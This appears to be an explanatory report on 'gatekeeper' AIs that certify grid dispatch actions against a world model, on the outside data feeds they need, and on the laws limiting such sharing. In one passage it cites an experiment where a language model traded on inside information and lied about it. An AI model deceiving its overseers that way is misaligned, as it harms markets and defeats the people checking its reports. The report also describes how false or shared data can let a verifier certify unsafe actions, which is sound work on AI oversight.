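# Cross-sector data feeds for AI gatekeepers: security and surveillance risks

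## What a gatekeeper AI is and why it needs outside data

A gatekeeper AI decides what another AI may do. The other AI might run part of a power grid, a supply chain or a mobile network. Before an action takes effect, the gatekeeper predicts its consequences using a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings. It allows the action only if a proof shows that the consequences stay within agreed safety limits. Infrastructures depend on one another, so a good enough world model may need data that belong to companies in other industries.

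The idea took its current form at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious and uncertain research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a £59 million ARIA programme, named electricity balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible areas for a first demonstration.

Behind the proposal lay a dissatisfaction with testing. Developers put a list of questions to a model and count the bad answers, or they ask skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. A failure that turns up this way is real, but a clean result means little, because users will later try prompts and software set-ups that no tester thought of. Dalrymple wanted a statement about the deployment itself: for every starting condition C in a large family of plausible ones,

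P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p,

where p is a small number that people have agreed on beforehand.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) widened the proposal into a class of designs that includes ARIA's gatekeeper. The paper calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together.

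### One dispatch decision, step by step

A hypothetical grid company uses an AI for dispatch, which means deciding minute by minute how much power each station produces. Late on a winter afternoon, the AI proposes raising a gas-fired station's output by 200 megawatts for the evening peak.

The first part is the world model, which takes the present state of the grid and a proposed action and predicts the possible flow on each line, voltage at each substation, and reserve left over. Dalrymple and colleagues write it as a function from a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observations. It returns a set because a single distribution is enough only if every uncertainty has known odds. The company can roughly estimate the odds of an error in a demand forecast from past forecasts, but the odds that a large factory will shut down in the next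 hour may be unknown. In that case the model has to include both possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for each. A set of distributions can also cover human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly.

The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. For the grid company, it might require that the chance of any line exceeding its rating in the next hour stay below one in 10,000. Such a specification concerns events in the world, whereas an ordinary software test concerns only a program's output for a given input. Dalrymple's own example is much broader. It limits to one in 10,000 the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Checking this means running the world model twice, once with the AI's action and once without.

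The verifier then checks whether the proposal meets the specification in the world model. In the strongest designs, it produces a certificate, which is a proof that a machine can check. Finding such a proof is hard, so the plan is to leave the search to a powerful AI that nobody needs to trust. Checking a finished proof is easier, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that converges on the true risk as computing time grows. If the certificate passes, the gatekeeper allows the extra 200 megawatts. Otherwise it refuses, and the company has to meet the peak some other way.

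These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the world model. If the model shows a power line in service that a repair crew switched off an hour ago, the remaining lines can overload even though the proof is valid.

### Why the model outgrows its owner's network

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the safety specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of assuming too many effects rather than too few. The specification determines which effects are relevant, regardless of who owns the equipment.

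The gas-fired station can produce another 200 megawatts only if the pipeline delivers gas at sufficient pressure for as long as the peak lasts. If the specification covers loss of supply to customers, the state of the pipeline is relevant, and someone else owns the pipeline. If some of its compressors run on electricity, a fault on the grid can also reduce the gas supply to the stations that power the grid. Dalrymple foresaw such links and asked for a modelling language in which experts from different fields could combine their models. One of the thesis's examples is a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on the power grid.

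Dalrymple and colleagues write, however, that the world model need not be a "complete" model of the world; how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Its predictions need not be precise either. A grid company could therefore limit the outside data it needs by writing a narrow specification that covers only its own lines. The guarantee would be correspondingly narrow, so the AI could cut off gas to a hospital's boiler and still satisfy the specification.

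One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. The paper replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, only less openly. This is a fair answer to the charge of false confidence, but it does less to show that the guarantee would be useful, because a gatekeeper whose model is very uncertain about the pipeline may have to refuse many harmless actions.

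Dalrymple's criteria for a good first application rule out problems where the main obstacle is observing the phenomenon in enough detail. Electricity dispatch passes that test, and so does gas, because the pipeline company already measures its pressure. But the grid company may not have that reading, and the criteria do not cover that difficulty.

### Three uses of data

A gatekeeper needs data for three different jobs, and only two of them call for a live connection.

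*Building the model* uses archived data. Dalrymple imagined AI assistants that would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, propose corrections where records contradict one another, and fit models to past measurements of a system in operation. Somebody has to repeat this work when conditions change, for instance when households install solar panels. But an operator (the organisation that runs an infrastructure or a market) could deliver the necessary data on a disk every few months.

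*Setting the present state*, by contrast, requires observation, because the gatekeeper could not deduce which switches are open this afternoon even from a perfect knowledge of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of toxicity. Whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law, so those facts have to be observed. In dispatch, the equivalent facts are the current loading of the lines, the output of each station and the pressure in the pipe, all of which change by the minute.

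In principle, a designer can avoid this need. Dalrymple's original inequality covers *every* plausible starting condition, so a certificate based on it could be issued once, before deployment, without knowledge of the grid's current state. But the AI must then be safe when it starts from the worst of these conditions, as well as from the actual one. The same thesis describes an alternative, run-time verification, in which a fast verifier certifies each action just before the AI takes it. A gatekeeper that works this way can consider only the grid's actual state, but it needs data on that state.

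Arithmetic from the paper shows why fresh data are useful. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in any one time step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With five-minute steps and an ε of one in 1,000, this lower bound is 98.8% over an hour (12 steps) and about 75% over a day (288 steps). Operators who want a strong guarantee from an imperfect model therefore have a reason to certify short stretches, starting each from a newly measured state.

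*Run-time monitoring* means checking during operation that incoming data still fit the world model. Dalrymple singles out the propositions that a safety proof relies on. If the certificate for the gas-fired station assumed a pipeline pressure above 50 bar and the reading drops to 46, the proof no longer applies, whatever the grid's own instruments show. Dalrymple and colleagues propose then disabling the main AI and handing over to a trustworthy backup system. However, a gatekeeper can detect that an assumption about a pipeline has failed only if it receives data from the pipeline.

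Setting the present state and run-time monitoring both need a feed, a continuing supply of data from an operator to the gatekeeper. If a proof depends on the condition of someone else's system, that system's operator has to supply the feed, or the proof has to work without it.

### How a feed can fail

The three standard categories of data failure in information security fit feeds well. *Confidentiality* fails when unauthorized people see the data. *Integrity* fails when tampering or accident makes the data wrong. *Availability* fails when the data arrive late or not at all.

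Leaks, interruptions and false data cause different kinds of harm. After a leak, the gatekeeper may still give correct verdicts, while the pipeline company and its customers bear the loss. If a feed stops, the gatekeeper may notice and can refuse or fall back on cautious assumptions. False data are harder to handle because they can leave the gatekeeper with a valid proof based on a wrong description of the grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) makes this argument about safety gates in electricity distribution. Such a gate establishes that an action is safe if its picture of the grid is right, but it often takes that picture from the same measurements and records as the AI it is supposed to check. When it does, agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the action is safe.

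### Where the idea stands

ARIA planned to find out by building one. Its call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot projects and set out a second phase, worth more than £8 million, for two to four of them. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using the system in real operation by 2028. Real-time power dispatch was listed first among the possible uses.

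Nine teams took part in the pilot phase. One project, SAGEflex, was about coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the team was to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for designing and comparing controllers. This is groundwork for a gatekeeper, and building a working one would take considerably more work.

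In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's planned £18 million of spending on machine learning. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each recent frontier model had been more capable than expected, and that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to buy. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical equipment, but let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. New money went to cybersecurity, where ARIA now backs eight projects with £22 million.

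ARIA gives a reason that goes beyond budgets. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than open access through a chat window, on the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from general availability. ARIA concedes that this hypothesis has proved false, and a gatekeeper protects only against the AI that people route through it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

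When ARIA turned to cybersecurity, it also moved away from the problem of outside data. It had noted in its 2024 call that verified software suits a simplified gatekeeper, one whose world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. A proof about a firewall depends on the firewall's code and on stated assumptions about attackers and hardware, so it needs no live data from other sectors, such as gas pressure readings. Ammann still lists run-time monitoring among the tools under development, and energy, transport, telecommunications and supply chains as fields to enter once the tools have matured.

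Outside ARIA, there appears to be no publicly known gatekeeper in operation that takes live feeds from several sectors. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes grid companies using AI to watch transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, but this is monitoring and forecasting rather than gatekeeping. AI that helps run the grid is still receiving development funding. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reports on US Department of Energy awards for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

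The closest examples of a gatekeeper AI are in research. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that a language model plan and explain, trusted solvers do the calculations, and separate checks test whether a proposal respects physical and operational limits. Xia built gates that follow this pattern. They check an AI agent's requests against a model of the network before any request takes effect, so they are small-scale gatekeepers, though without formal certificates. Xia tested them on a simulated distribution network with 26 solar installations, and every input came from the electricity sector: grid sensors, solar inverters, load forecasts, network records and smart meters.

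Nobody can yet observe what happens when a gatekeeper AI draws on gas, telecoms and market data at once. The evidence has to come from partly similar systems, such as grid operators' control rooms, digital twins of infrastructure (computer models that track a real network) and financial market surveillance. How well each finding applies to a gatekeeper AI depends on how closely the system studied resembles one.

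## Which data it needs, how detailed and how fresh

The grid company in the dispatch example measures its own lines, substations and reserves. Its gatekeeper depends on other organisations for all other data. Six kinds of outside data, from gas pipelines, telecoms networks, markets, large customers, small generators and weather forecasters, can change the gatekeeper's verdict, which is its decision to allow or refuse an action.

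No published standard appears to specify how detailed or fresh these data must be. The tolerances in the table are estimates for a gatekeeper that certifies dispatch in five-minute steps. They are based on current practice at grid operators, where people make the decisions.

| Source | Detail needed | Delay tolerated | Who holds the data | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipelines | Lowest pressure and deliveries to expect at each power station over the next few hours; which stations have firm rights to gas | Minutes in a shortage, about an hour otherwise; months for the rights | Pipeline companies; station owners hold the supply agreements | Stations that the plan counts on run out of fuel |
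| Telecoms networks | Which links carry grid commands; hours of backup power at each site | Months for the map, minutes for faults | Telecoms companies | After a power cut, the grid company cannot switch equipment remotely |
| Markets | Accepted offers, prices, start-up times and output limits | One market round; minutes for changes on the day | The exchange or grid operator | The plan relies on output that nobody will deliver |
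| Large customers | Demand at each supply point; what stops if that point fails; backup power | Minutes for demand, months for the rest | Airports, data centres, factories | A minor fault for the grid closes an airport |
| Small generators | Combined output by area; the voltage at which they disconnect | Minutes for output; an update whenever settings change | Owners, inverter makers, local distribution companies | Output disappears within seconds and the grid company cannot tell how much |
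| Weather | Temperature, wind and ice by district | About an hour | Forecasting companies | Demand rises while power stations freeze |

Much of this data changes slowly. An airport's internal wiring, the batteries at a telephone mast and the voltage at which a solar inverter switches off may stay the same for years, so the owners could send these details in a document. Only pressures, outputs, demands, offers, faults and forecasts need a feed.

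Weather data are the easiest to get, because vendors sell them. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, receives hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, starting six days ahead, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Market data can be older than they look, because PJM closes its day-ahead market at 11:00. A power station's offer for 18:00 the next day is at least 31 hours old when that hour arrives, unless the owner has updated it.

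The telecoms row is based on engineering logic, not a documented failure. A grid company sends commands over telecoms links, and the equipment those links depend on often runs on the grid company's electricity. If the AI's plan for a fault includes opening a switch remotely two hours into a power cut, but the nearest mast has only one hour of battery power, the plan will fail. The gatekeeper could not have predicted this from the grid's own measurements.

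### What a pipeline feed is worth in megawatts

On the winter evening in the example, demand is 10,000 MW. The company can call on 11,500 MW of supply, including 3,000 MW from gas-fired power stations that depend on the same pipeline. The safety specification requires supply to cover demand.

Without data from the pipeline, the gatekeeper has to use a conservative bound, which assumes the worst case for everything it cannot observe. Here, the worst case is that the pipeline fails completely, leaving 11,500 − 3,000 = 8,500 MW. This is 1,500 MW too little, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The company could fix the plan by adding 1,500 MW of reserve that does not need the pipeline.

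Alternatively, the pipeline company could supply a feed that lets the gatekeeper establish that at most 500 MW will be lost that evening. The worst case is then 11,000 MW, and the plan passes. The feed removes the need for 1,500 MW of reserve and leaves another 1,000 MW to spare.

The feed can be very coarse. The gatekeeper reaches the same verdict for any bound on the loss up to 1,500 MW, so it doesn't need the pressure at every compressor. It needs one number that holds for the evening. A contract in which the pipeline company promises that number might work as well. The precision required depends on the margin. If demand rises to 11,200 MW, only 300 MW is spare, and a bound of 500 MW is too loose to help. Very high winter demand for electricity tends to coincide with very high demand for gas, so the gatekeeper would need its most precise pipeline data on the evenings when the pipeline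 is hardest to predict.

The calculation also assumes that whatever disrupts the pipeline will not affect the other 8,500 MW. Two American winter storms show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### What the winter storms tested

Both storms led to joint inquiries by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The two bodies studied grids run by people, but their findings apply to a gatekeeper to the extent that it would depend on the same stations, pipelines and paperwork.

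In February 2021, extreme cold caused 4,124 breakdowns, partial losses of output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) attributes 27.3% of them to natural gas supply problems. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. The Texas grid operator had to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected with the outages.

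Gas supply also depended on electricity. When grid operators disconnected customers, they cut power to gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. A gatekeeper checking a plan to disconnect customers would need to know which circuits serve gas equipment. A list of those circuits, updated every few months, would let it refuse the plan beforehand, whereas a gas pressure feed would show the damage only afterwards.

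Legal rights to gas mattered too. Of the gas-fired units that had unplanned outages in 2021, only 29% had firm agreements for both the gas and its transport. The others could lose their supply to customers with better rights even while the pipeline was working. Firm agreements didn't guarantee that a unit would keep running, but a gatekeeper still needs data on each unit's priority for gas as well as on pipeline pressure.

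Winter Storm Elliott hit a larger and better connected grid in December 2022. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable, about 13% of what was expected to be available on the eastern US grid that winter, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Gas production fell by 16% across the 48 contiguous states and by 23 to 54% in the Marcellus and Utica shale formations. Two pipelines that draw on the same wells can therefore fail together. If some of the 8,500 MW in the example depended on gas from a second pipeline out of the same field, the true worst case would be lower than 8,500 MW, and a gatekeeper that treated the pipelines as independent would miss it.

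Even a perfect gas feed would have left most of the outages and other failures during Elliott unexplained. Gas supply problems caused only 20% of them. Frozen equipment caused 31%, and mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell, caused 41%.

PJM is a useful test case because it already had good contacts with the gas industry. It held weekly calls from November to March with all the major interstate pipeline operators in its area, and had agreements with most of them under US rules on sharing pipeline data. On the morning of 23 December, the operators reported that their pipelines held plenty of gas and their systems were ready for the cold. PJM entered the day with about 158,000 MW of capacity against a forecast peak of about 127,000 MW. Demand then reached 136,010 MW while large numbers of power stations dropped out. PJM had little or no notice of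 92% of the generator failures, and very few owners had updated their data to show fuel or other problems. PJM avoided disconnecting customers, but it had most lacked prompt and honest reports from power stations, which are part of the electricity sector.

Some of the data that grid operators did have were wrong. FERC and NERC found that more than 75% of the freezing failures during Elliott happened at temperatures *above* the units' documented operating limits, and the share in 2021 was 81%. A world model built on those documents would have shown the stations running normally, and a gatekeeper could have certified a plan that relied on those stations. This is an inference from human-run grids, but a strong one, because a proof cannot correct a wrong number in its premises. The cold also disabled instruments. One Texas coal unit shut down while producing 577 MW because a frozen sensing line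 gave a false reading of its boiler's water level.

The official response was modest. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the Elliott inquiry urged a standards board to bring gas and electricity companies together to improve communication in severe cold. Gas producers and processors, which fall outside FERC's jurisdiction, did not give the investigators all the data they asked for.

### How long a reading stays good

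A 500 MW bound on the pipeline's losses holds only for a limited time. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of error in each five-minute step, the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from Dalrymple and colleagues supports only about 75% confidence in a plan after a day. This figure is a lower limit, because the model can be wrong without causing harm.

If the company certifies one hour at a time, the 24 hourly certificates, each good to 98.8%, still multiply to 75% over the day. Fresh data help when they make each step less likely to be wrong. If a feed reduces the error chance per step from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the lower limit for the day rises from 75% to about 97%.

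A strict specification requires much more. The earlier example allowed a chance of one in 10,000 per hour that a line exceeds its rating. Even if the model predicts no overload, its chance of error over the 12 steps of that hour must stay below one in 10,000, or about one in 120,000 per step. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, the company would need about 360,000 steps in a row without an error, which would take about 3.4 years. Those years would also have to include the rare weather in which the model is most likely to fail.

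Errors cluster in storms. PJM lost another 1,400 MW of generation between 4:20 and 4:25 a.m. on 24 December 2022, a single step in the example. An error rate averaged over calm months is a poor guide to a night like that, so the gatekeeper would need a separate and much higher ε for storms. The lower limit would then fall quickly, and the gatekeeper would refuse more plans when the grid company has the fewest alternatives.

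Some failures happen too fast for any data feed to help a dispatcher. On 28 April 2025 the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, reconstructs the sequence. Wind and solar plants producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. The cascade took 24 seconds, less than a tenth of one five-minute step.

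The cause was rising voltage. When it rose too high, generators that had helped hold it down disconnected, which raised it further and caused more of them to disconnect. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French grid companies had taken steps to calm oscillations in the network. These steps worked but also raised the voltage, which still stayed within the permitted range. A gatekeeper is meant to catch side effects like this, and to do so it would have needed data on how close the voltage was to the level at which generators disconnect automatically.

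That level is a setting on each plant's protection equipment. It rarely changes, and the grid company could have had it months in advance. However, the panel found that many settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so a model that assumed compliance would have been too optimistic. People operated this grid, so it is uncertain whether a gatekeeper would have refused the calming measures or found a better option. But a correct list of settings was the data most likely to have helped, and a faster feed could not have made up for errors in that list.

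Slow equipment would also have limited the benefit of faster data. Spanish operators connected shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

### Data that nobody recorded

The investigation of the Iberian blackout shows how much of a power system its operator cannot see, even after the event and when the law supports the investigators. In May 2025, ENTSO-E's president and board chair wrote to the Spanish government that third parties, mainly distribution companies and generators, were reluctant to share data and cited confidentiality (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reported that every party had sent some data by July, but the experts were still checking whether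 it was complete. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that the expert panel had received timely data from Portugal and France but still lacked some of the data it needed from Spain when it wrote its factual report that autumn.

Persistence and legal pressure can extract only data that exist. In its final report of March 2026, the panel still could not identify why some generating units had tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings, or none that covered the event, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Some records also lacked timestamps accurate enough to order events a fraction of a second apart. The grid company could not fully see parts of the system, so the panel had to estimate how much generation had disappeared there.

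The panel estimated the losses from generators below 1 MW, such as solar panels on houses, partly from one inverter company's report of which of its devices had tripped. These devices matter to the grid only in aggregate, and the best record of their behaviour may be held by a manufacturer that has no role in running the grid.

A gatekeeper would have a harder task than the investigators, who had almost 11 months to explain one event. It would have minutes to anticipate events that have not happened. ENTSO-E has since called for better monitoring and closer exchange of data among the companies involved. A gatekeeper could not model these parts of the grid until such measures were in place, because some of the measurements it would need are not being taken.

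### What happens at the customer's end

A few weeks before the Iberian blackout, a much smaller failure exposed a different gap. Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London. The fire cut off 71,655 customers, including part of Heathrow Airport, and at 01:11 the next morning Heathrow's managers decided to close the airport. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by NESO, the company that operates Britain's electricity system, reconstructs who knew what.

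Heathrow has three independent electricity supply points. Its owner knew that losing any one of them would stop critical systems, and that engineers would need 10 to 12 hours to reconfigure the airport's internal network. It had judged such a loss unlikely. NESO and the owners of the transmission and distribution networks knew that North Hyde supplied the airport, but not what would happen if that supply failed. The review found no rule that required them to find out.

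The event barely affected the national grid. It removed 96 megavolt-amperes of demand (roughly 96 MW) when the country was using 23,540 MW, and frequency and voltage stayed within their permitted ranges. A gatekeeper that checked dispatch only against limits on frequency and voltage would not have rejected a plan that put this substation at risk, because neither its specification nor its data would have covered the harm.

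Measuring Heathrow's demand more often would not have helped. Three large data centres lost their supply from the same substation and kept working on their own generators, so a site's demand in megawatts does not show how an interruption will affect it. The effect depended on how each site was wired and what backup it had. The airport could have supplied this information in a single document, without a live feed.

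A gatekeeper cannot collect such documents from every customer, so it would help to know which customers to ask. In Britain, energy networks are not told which of their customers count as critical national infrastructure (CNI), the facilities and systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. Most CNI operators know their own status but are unlikely to know each other's, because the government regards the list as extremely sensitive. The Cabinet Office and two security agencies have been building a database, the CNI Knowledge Base, to map dependencies across 13 sectors. In June 2025 the last step, an assessment of how failures spread between sectors, was unfinished and had no completion date. The assessment depended partly on voluntary contributions from operators.

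### Asking another AI what it will do

Market data raise a problem that physical measurements, such as the pressure in a pipe, do not. A bid shows what a company is willing to do under the conditions it expects, so if the gatekeeper allows an action that moves the price, other companies will change their bids, and AIs will increasingly make these changes.

The world model can represent these reactions as a set of possibilities, as it does other human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow a rigorous model for the engineering alongside a weaker one for the social side. This requires less data about the bidders, but the plan needs more reserve. If any of five power companies might withdraw an offer, the plan has to work without any one of them, and perhaps without several at once.

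A proposal from finance would replace some of that guesswork with AI-to-AI links. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), two economists who study systemic risk, want central banks and financial regulators to set up these links with the systems they need to understand, including those of private firms. They argue that AI can compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, which is too fast for officials to request data and wait for a reply. They would combine the links with the authorities' own AI expertise and with "triggered facilities", support that starts when a preset condition is met.

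The proposal is for supervising banks and markets, so it would have to be adapted to electricity dispatch. It is attractive because the gatekeeper could use a link to ask a power company's AI hypothetical questions, such as what it would offer if the price doubled at six o'clock. Records of past bids cannot show this directly.

An answer of this kind still can't be treated as a measurement, because the other AI may predict its own behaviour badly or its owner may gain from a misleading reply. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model told to obey securities law traded illegally on inside information and lied about it. The centre also expects private firms to extend their lead over supervisors in the use of AI. A gatekeeper could use the answers to choose among plans, but it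 would be unwise to base a certificate on them unless the company were bound to act as its AI had said.

### When more data would change nothing

Despite these failures, there is good evidence for limiting data collection. ARIA's founding thesis favored restraint too, recommending first applications in which observation is not the main obstacle.

In July 2018, oil samples from the transformer at North Hyde showed a moisture level that the owner's guidance treats as a sign of an imminent fault. Staff recorded the reading, but nobody took the required action, and in 2022 the owner deferred basic maintenance. A gatekeeper could in principle make better use of such data because it would read every record each time, but only if someone had connected the database to the world model and written down what the reading implied.

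Extra detail also takes more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable, though it loses some accuracy. In the reserve example, a better feed that tightened the pipeline's possible loss from 500 to 100 MW would give the verifier more to process without changing the verdict.

But ARIA's advice is about where to begin, and it does not show that a gatekeeper can do without the remaining data. The grid company already has most of the electricity data that are easy to measure, such as flows on large lines and the output of big stations. The surprises came from the true temperature at which a station freezes, the protection settings of Spanish solar plants, and the wiring of an airport. A first project that avoids hard-to-observe problems can prove that the mathematics and software work, but its success would be little evidence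 that a gatekeeper could handle responsibility for all the consequences of dispatch.

A more useful test for any proposed feed is whether some plausible reading from it would change a verdict. The pipeline feed passes on an evening with 1,500 MW to spare but fails on a mild night with 4,000 MW to spare, because the plan would then survive the loss of the whole pipeline. The company can apply this test only if it already knows that the dependency exists. Before March 2025, nobody at NESO could have said that information about Heathrow's wiring was worth having. Slow data, such as maps, protection settings and supply agreements, therefore come first. They are cheaper to deliver than live measurements, and they show the grid company where a verdict could depend on a feed.

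## Laws and commercial interests that keep the data apart

A pipeline company may have good reason, or a legal duty, to withhold a reading from the gatekeeper even when that reading would decide the verdict. Pressure readings can move energy prices, a power company's offers interest its rivals, a map of backup supplies would help a saboteur, and a smart meter shows when a family is at home. Different laws cover each kind of data. Their drafters had grid companies, traders, software firms and public agencies in mind, so how the laws would apply to a gatekeeper AI has to be inferred from those cases.

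All of these laws and interests would apply to the following hypothetical fault. At 16:00 on the winter afternoon of the dispatch example, a compressor on the gas pipeline stops. At 16:01 the pipeline company reports this through its feed to the grid company's gatekeeper, estimating that the remaining gas will support only 1,000 of the 3,000 MW of power stations on that pipeline. Supply for the evening falls from 11,500 to 9,500 MW, below the demand of 10,000 MW, so the gatekeeper refuses the dispatch AI's plan. The public hears of the fault at 16:45, 44 minutes after the grid company. A trader who knew of it early could buy 500 megawatt-hours for that evening at £100 each, sell them at £400 after the news, and make £150,000.

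| Kind of data | Who may receive it | Passing it on | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline and grid operating data (US) | Interstate pipelines and grid companies | Not to third parties or trading staff | Allowed, to run the system |
| Energy inside information (EU, UK) | People who need it for their work | Only in the normal course of that work | No trading, but grid operators may buy energy to keep the system secure |
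| Rivals' prices and plans | An independent body, such as an exchange | Not to rivals, even through a shared tool | Can break the law even if no rival sees the data |
| Telecoms customer records (US) | Anyone the customer names in writing | As the customer agrees | Needs the same permission as disclosure |
| Telecoms outage reports (US) | The regulator and approved public agencies | To people who need them for public safety | Allowed, for public safety |
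| Infrastructure weaknesses (US) | Approved recipients with a need to know | Only to other approved recipients | Official warnings allowed if they hide the source |
| Smart-meter readings (EU, UK) | Organisations with a legal basis | For a compatible purpose | Counts as processing, so needs a legal basis too |

### News that moves the energy price

In the United States the pipeline company may send its reading at 16:01. FERC's *Communication of Operational Information Between Natural Gas Pipelines and Electric Transmission Operators* (Order 787, 2013) permits this. Pipelines and grid companies had hesitated to exchange private data because the law forbids them to favour one customer unduly over another. FERC reasoned that giving a grid company more data than the pipeline's customers get is not undue favouritism, because the grid company generally does not buy transport on the pipeline and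 needs the data to keep a physical system running.

FERC allows operators to share a broad range of information, including the pressure and flow at every point where gas enters or leaves a pipeline, the quantities booked for individual power stations, and power cuts that affect compressors. A gas suppliers' association, a power company and a state regulator wanted tighter limits. FERC declined because it did not think anyone could list in advance everything that operators would need. But sharing is voluntary, so a pipeline company may withhold its readings.

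FERC attached a No-Conduit Rule to the order. A company that receives data under the order may not pass them to a third party or to its own "marketing function employees" (broadly, the staff who sell energy on the wholesale market), either directly or through a contractor or anyone else.

The rule allows companies to act on the data. Washington Gas, a gas distributor, worried that staff who *buy* gas could also misuse the information. FERC left these buyers out of the ban because a grid company that hears of a pipeline problem may have to tell them to get more gas for another power station. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper could refuse a plan because of the compressor fault. Here the plan comes from the grid company's own dispatch AI, so the data stay inside the company. If one gatekeeper served many companies, most of them would be third parties under the rule, and a refusal could reveal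 the fault to them.

FERC expected occasional conversations, and estimated that each company would take part in about 12 a year, lasting half an hour each. A gatekeeper that reads a feed every five minutes would do so 105,120 times a year. The order sets no limit on frequency, so a continuous feed looks lawful, but FERC weighed the risks of a far smaller flow of data.

The order covers interstate pipelines and the grid companies that FERC regulates, but not local gas distributors, although New York's grid operator told FERC that most gas-fired power stations in its area get their gas through a distributor. FERC was willing to consider exceptions case by case, and California's grid operator already had permission to tell gas companies about power station outages under non-disclosure agreements. But FERC rejected a challenge by the distributor National Fuel to the limits in PJM's rules.

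Order 787 has remained in place since FERC (2014) refused to reopen it. RTO Insider's *FERC Order 787* reports that PJM and nine pipelines signed a sharing agreement. A notice summarised by Govly (2026) still describes the data exchanges as voluntary.

FERC's *Standards for Business Practices of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2026) gives pipelines until 1 January 2027 to post the gas scheduled for each directly connected power station in a dedicated place on their websites. It also requires their critical notices to state which areas or equipment a problem affects. Pipelines already had to supply this information in machine-readable form, so the gain is mainly in convenience. A gatekeeper can use these public postings without permission, but it cannot tell from a station's scheduled gas whether the pressure will hold after a compressor stops.

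The European Union treats the same fault mainly as a matter of market abuse. Its Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) defines inside information as information that is precise, not yet public, related to wholesale energy products, and likely to affect their prices significantly. *ACER Updates its REMIT Manual And FAQS to Report Inside Information*, from Lithuania's energy regulator VERT, restates this test. News of a fault that takes away 2,000 MW on a winter evening would almost certainly qualify.

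People who hold such information may not trade on it or recommend that others trade. They may disclose it only in the normal course of their work, under the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Prohibition of insider trading* (2024). The pipeline company can therefore tell the grid company if the grid company owes it a duty of confidentiality. Otherwise, the pipeline company would have to tell the whole market at the same time.

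Whether the recipient may act on the data depends on who it is. REMIT exempts transmission operators that buy electricity or gas to keep the system secure, so the grid company may buy 500 MW of reserve at 16:05. A power company that learned of the fault from the gatekeeper and bought first would be breaking the law. *Insider trading prohibition under REMIT* explains that since 2024 the ban on insider trading has also covered cancelling or amending an earlier order because of inside information. If a gatekeeper explained a refusal to a power company's AI by mentioning the pipeline, and the AI then withdrew its offers for the evening, the company could therefore be liable. In Britain, which kept REMIT after leaving the EU, intentional or reckless use of inside information can be a crime, according to the regulations published on Better Regulation.

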